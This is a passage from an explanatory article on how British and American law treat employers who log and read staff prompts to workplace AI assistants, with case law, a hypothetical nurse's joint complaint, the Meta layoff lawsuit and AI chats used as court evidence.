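In September 2026, Illingworth said nobody had shown that an employer had disciplined someone for what they typed into a company AI tool. As of early December, no public case appears to contradict this. The nearest British cases involve other kinds of records. In one, an accountancy firm dismissed a woman for just over an hour of private browsing, which it had recorded with hidden spyware. She won more than £14,000, according to IBTimes UK's *Worker Fired for Shopping Online at Lunch Break Wins £14,000*. In another, managers read an employee's personal WhatsApp messages on her work computer.

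But the lack of a case is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. BT dismissed Caird in February 2025, and the tribunal sent out its judgment that November. Someone sacked over a prompt in the summer of 2026 might not have a judgment until well into 2027. Many disputes end in a private settlement, and in the United States many go to private arbitration. An employer might also learn from a prompt that someone is looking for another job, then dismiss them and give a different reason, which would be very hard to detect from outside.

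### The British rules on reading messages

The leading privacy case is Bărbulescu v Romania, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2017. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, had set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company recorded his messages for about a week and produced a 45-page transcript, which included intimate exchanges with his fiancée. It then dismissed him for using the account privately. By 11 votes to six, the court held that Romania's courts had failed to protect his private life. It said that national courts should consider these questions:

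- Did the employer tell staff in advance that it might monitor them, and how?
- How far did the monitoring go, and did it cover the content of messages or only the fact that someone had sent them?
- Did the employer have a good enough reason? Reading the content requires a stronger one.
- Would a less intrusive method have worked?
- What did the employer do with the results?
- Did staff have adequate safeguards, especially against an employer reading content without warning them first?

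British courts must take such rulings into account. If Ruth's bank had told staff about its logs, it could probably justify reading one agent session after a payment to an unknown account, but it would struggle to justify searching six months of everyone's prompts for "Hale". A sentence in a welcome email would help with the first question, but not much with the others.

Britain's data protection regulator published guidance on monitoring workers in October 2023, about a month before Microsoft released Copilot to large businesses. British data protection law still resembles the EU's, so under the guidance employers also need a lawful basis, a clear purpose and, for high-risk monitoring, an impact assessment. They should choose the least intrusive method, tell workers about it and normally ask for their views. Secret monitoring is acceptable only in exceptional circumstances, such as a suspected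 crime, and senior managers must authorize it.

The guidance also restricts using the results for a new purpose, except when they reveal conduct that no employer could reasonably ignore. A bank might cite this exception if a security search turned up Ruth's draft complaint. But the serious conduct in the complaint is the early approval of loans, so the exception would justify investigating her manager, not her.

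A breach of privacy doesn't automatically make a dismissal unfair. In the WhatsApp case, *Ms K L Coleman v Thermoelectric Conversion Systems Ltd* (2026), the Employment Tribunal held that the company had in effect unfairly dismissed an employee who had resigned. HR Grapevine (2026) reports that the company had asked staff to put their personal WhatsApp accounts on its computers, and managers used her messages in disciplinary proceedings. The company had also stopped her union companion from taking a proper part in a hearing, so the award of around £8,000 was not for the loss of privacy alone.

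In another case, the financial regulator, the FCA, dismissed an employee, Mr Alom, after finding that he had sent a colleague an anonymous email, which he denied. He argued on appeal that the FCA had searched his work computer too widely. Mayer Brown's *UK disciplinary hearings* (2025) explains that the appeal tribunal let the dismissal stand despite apparent shortcomings in the procedure.

### A consultation without an outcome

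On July 8, 2026, the British government began consulting on whether it needed new rules for workplace monitoring. According to Pinsent Masons, it offered three options and didn't say which it preferred:

1. Guidance with no legal force.
2. A statutory code of practice, together with guidance.
3. A law requiring employers to consult workers before they introduce certain monitoring technologies.

BDBF's *Government launches consultation on regulating workplace monitoring technologies* says that under the third option, an employer that failed to consult could have to pay "protective awards", a form of compensation for the affected workers. The Department for Business and Trade's *Make Work Pay* says the rules would cover England, Wales and Scotland.

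The consultation closed on September 30. The government does not appear to have chosen an option, and a December 3 article was still headlined *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools* (Hodge, 2026). The communication workers' union argued in its submission that monitoring increases stress and sickness absence and so costs employers money too, according to the summary in CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *CWU response to government consultation on workplace monitoring technologies* (2026).

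The proposed definition would probably cover an assistant's logs. According to Global Workplace Insider (2026), it includes any digital tool an employer uses to gather or analyse information about its workers, or to make decisions based on that information, and the examples include tools that observe communications. But the duty to consult would apply only to some technologies, and an employer could argue that it had bought the assistant to draft letters. A statutory code would help less with the decision to buy a tool, but it could limit who may search the logs afterwards. Employers must already follow data protection, equality, employment, human rights, and health and safety law, according to Birketts.

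### American law: consent and notice

The United States has no general federal law that requires employers to justify monitoring their staff. The Wiretap Act, which Congress extended to electronic messages in 1986, forbids intercepting them, but two exceptions usually cover employers. The first applies if one party to the communication consents, and courts often accept that employees consent by continuing to use a system after a clear warning. The second allows a business to use certain equipment to monitor communications in the ordinary course of its work.

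Both exceptions have limits. In Watkins v. L.M. Berry (1983), a company that monitored its staff's sales calls overheard a saleswoman telling a friend about a job interview. The appeals court held that she had agreed to the monitoring of sales calls, not personal ones. Under the business exception, the employer could listen to a personal call only long enough to tell that it was personal. That rule is hard to apply to an assistant's log, because software that copies every prompt doesn't stop when the conversation turns private.

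Most courts that have considered the question apply the Wiretap Act only to messages captured in transit. A separate law on stored messages punishes unauthorized access, so an employer that reads transcripts from its own business account rarely breaks it. An inference hook, which sends a prompt to the employer's server before Claude answers, looks more like interception, so an employer that uses one has more reason to get clear consent.

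Some states go further. Connecticut, Delaware and New York require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring. In New York, employers must give new employees written notice, get their acknowledgement and post the notice where staff can see it. The fines run from $500 for a first offence to $3,000 for a third, which are small amounts for a bank. In California, employees of larger companies can request a copy of the personal information their employer holds about them, which could include their prompts. California also generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before anyone records it.

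Elsewhere, an employee may get no specific notice. ABC News reports that Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the Associated Press that people using an employer's computer should expect some monitoring.

### Complaining together and reporting wrongdoing

American law gives employees stronger protection when they act together. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 lets most private-sector employees work together to improve their pay or conditions, whether or not they have a union. An employer may not punish them for this or spy on them to find out who is involved. The Act also protects an employee who is trying alone to start or prepare group action. It doesn't protect supervisors, government employees or farm workers.

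The National Labor Relations Act doesn't give employees a general right to use their employer's equipment. In 2019 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, ruled that employers may usually restrict their email and computer systems to work use, provided they don't single out union or other protected activity. A company could probably restrict an AI assistant in the same way.

Enforcement has been uneven. For most of 2025 the board had too few members to decide cases. In February that year its acting chief lawyer withdrew a 2022 memo that proposed treating some intrusive monitoring as presumptively illegal. Even so, in July 2026 one of the board's judges ordered the software company Atlassian to reinstate an outspoken engineer, according to Human Resources Director's *Atlassian ordered to reinstate engineer sacked over Slack clash with leadership* (2026). An employer can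 ask the full board to review such an order. The board can require reinstatement and back pay, but it can't fine an employer, even for repeated violations.

Whistleblower protection depends on the industry, the type of wrongdoing and who receives the report. If Ruth worked for a bank listed on an American stock exchange, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act could protect a complaint to her own managers, provided she reasonably believed the early loans involved certain kinds of fraud. The Dodd-Frank Act offers larger financial remedies, but only to people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission, so Ruth could lose those larger remedies by complaining to her managers first.

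A broader British rule protects workers from their first day on the job if they tell their employer about a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and reasonably believe that doing so is in the public interest.

### A nurse's joint complaint

Suppose a nurse, Grace Tully, works at a hospital that gives its staff an AI assistant. After a night when three nurses had 28 patients, she types, "Joan, Dev and I want to write to the chief nurse about staffing. Mr Avery in bed 9 waited an hour for pain relief." The assistant drafts the letter.

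A leak-prevention tool flags the patient's name, and a security analyst opens the chat. The analyst sees that the hospital's contract allows patient data in the assistant and closes the alert. That afternoon the ward manager, who has heard a rumour, asks the analyst which nurses are responsible for the complaint.

| | Britain | United States (private hospital) |
|---|---|---|
| Log the chat | Yes, if the hospital has a lawful reason, has told staff and has assessed the risks | Usually yes, with a clear policy; some states require notice |
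| Read it after the alert | Yes, as far as needed to check for a leak | Yes, for the same purpose |
| Search for the organizers | Very unlikely to be lawful | No, if the aim is to watch protected activity |
| Act on the patient's name | Yes, but proportionately | Yes, if it applies the same rule to everyone |
| Punish the complaint | No, if the letter qualifies as whistleblowing; less clear before she sends it | No, even at the drafting stage, if the Act covers her |

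The analyst should refuse the manager in both countries. In Britain, identifying people who complain is a different purpose from preventing leaks, which is why the hospital collected the chat. A National Health Service hospital also has to respect Grace's right to private life directly, because it is a public authority. In the United States, giving the manager the names could be illegal surveillance of a group complaint.

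Before Grace sends the letter, American law may protect her better than British law. Her prompt names two colleagues and a shared grievance, so it is good evidence that she was preparing to act with others. British whistleblowing law protects people who disclose information, and typing a draft might not count as disclosure. Grace could argue that she did disclose the information to the hospital, since it receives the log, but no tribunal appears to have ruled on that argument. She might instead claim ordinary unfair dismissal, but that generally requires two years' service, a minimum that falls to six months in January 2027.

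She could lose her American protection if she were a charge nurse who used her own judgment to assign other nurses to patients, because the Act might then treat her as a supervisor. If she worked at a public hospital, she would depend on state law and the constitution. Many states also protect health workers who report unsafe care. If a California hospital punishes a nurse within 120 days of her complaint, the law presumes the complaint was the reason unless the hospital proves otherwise, but the 120 days can't start while her letter is still a draft.

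Once the nurses send the letter, the hospital can investigate without reading the chat. Kingsley Napley (2026) advises British employers who receive an AI-drafted grievance to ask the employee to explain in their own words what happened and what they want. The assistant may have turned a complaint about one night into five allegations, and the hospital would find that out sooner by talking to Grace than by reading her prompts.

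### The lawsuit against Meta

Employers can also use records of how much someone uses AI, without reading any prompts. On July 13, 2026, 26 anonymous employees sued Meta over its plan to lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. Carlton Fields reports that the plaintiffs allege Meta's AI tools scored and ranked employees using keystrokes, emails, documents and browser history. According to an analysis carried by Euronext, the alleged measures also included how many tokens each person used in AI tools.

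All 26 had taken protected leave, and they claim that Meta failed to allow for it (Fortune, 2026). Suppose, for example, that two engineers each use a million tokens a month, but one takes four months of parental leave. Over a year, one uses 12 million tokens and the other eight million, so a ranking by total use would put the parent lower even though both used the same amount per month worked. Dividing each total by the months worked would correct this.

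The lawsuit also describes monitoring software that appears to be the program Meta paused in June after staff protested. According to The Next Web's *Meta sued by 26 employees who say its AI systems targeted workers*, the complaint alleges that an engineer announced the software in an internal post that few people would see, and that some teams never received a consent prompt. If true, this weakens any argument that those employees agreed to the monitoring.

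Meta says that people made all the layoff decisions. That may be true, but it wouldn't settle the case, because a manager who relies on a score that doesn't account for leave can still treat someone unfairly. The plaintiffs would need to show what the managers saw, and Meta holds most of those records.

Judge William Orrick refused to halt the layoffs. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* reports that he found "serious questions going to the merits" but that the plaintiffs had not yet proved irreparable injury. He left open the possibility of a later order for employees whose visas depended on their jobs. There appears to have been no ruling on the merits since then, and Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026) still described the case the same way in October. The plaintiffs are pursuing their individual claims in arbitration, so the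 public may never learn how the scores worked.

### AI chats as evidence

Courts have begun to decide whether people must hand over their chats with AI. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026) reports that the Washington Post found chat logs in the public records of a dozen recent legal proceedings. In many of them, investigators had taken the logs from the user's own device, so the developer's promise not to store chats would not have kept the logs from them.

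American judges have reached different results. In Warner v. Gilbarco, a woman who was suing her former employer for discrimination without a lawyer used ChatGPT to help draft court documents. Fisher Phillips' *Can Your AI Chat History Be Used Against You in a Lawsuit?* reports that a federal court in Michigan protected this material on February 10, 2026, under the work-product rule, which covers documents prepared for a lawsuit. The same month, in United States v. Heppner, a federal judge in New York allowed prosecutors to use a defendant's exchanges with Claude. The defendant had consulted Claude without instructions from his lawyers, and the judge held that neither the work-product rule nor attorney-client privilege applied.

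The facts explain part of the difference, since Warner was acting as her own lawyer, while Heppner had lawyers he could have asked. Neither case involved an assistant supplied by the opposing side. If Grace used the hospital's assistant to plan a lawsuit against the hospital, the hospital would already have the text. She could still ask a court to forbid the hospital from using it, but American courts tend to consider whether the employer had warned staff that it might read such material. She would be much safer using her own account on her own device. In 2010 New Jersey's highest court protected an employee's emails to her lawyer because she had sent them from a personal account, even though she used a company laptop.

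In Britain, parties to a tribunal case can expect to disclose relevant AI chats. DAC Beachcroft warns employers that what managers type into Copilot or ChatGPT during a misconduct case, and the replies, will probably be disclosable. Lewis Silkin (2025) expects tribunals to favour narrow requests clearly linked to the dispute, and to reject a general question like "Did you use ChatGPT?" as a fishing expedition.

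The law on privilege is less settled. Tughans' *AI in employment disputes* quotes a 2026 immigration tribunal that distinguished "open" tools such as ChatGPT from "closed" ones such as Copilot. In the tribunal's view, putting a client's letter into ChatGPT places it in the public domain and gives up privilege. This describes ChatGPT poorly, because other users can't normally read a private chat, and a business contract covers enterprise accounts. The remark was also brief, and a later tribunal could reasonably disagree.

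Evidence prepared with AI can still have value. Illingworth describes a Greek speaker without a lawyer who used ChatGPT to write her witness statement in a sexual harassment case. The other side objected, but according to de Castro, the tribunal refused to reconsider its decision on that ground.

The BT manager who heard Caird's appeal recorded the meeting, and Copilot turned the transcript into summary notes. The tribunal received the notes but not the transcript, so it couldn't check whether Copilot had left out anything Caird said in his defence.

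Disclosure can also help employees. If Grace's manager had asked the assistant for reasons to dismiss her, that prompt could be the best evidence in her case. If the hospital deleted all chats after 30 days, her drafts would be more private, but the manager's prompt might be gone before she found a lawyer to request it.
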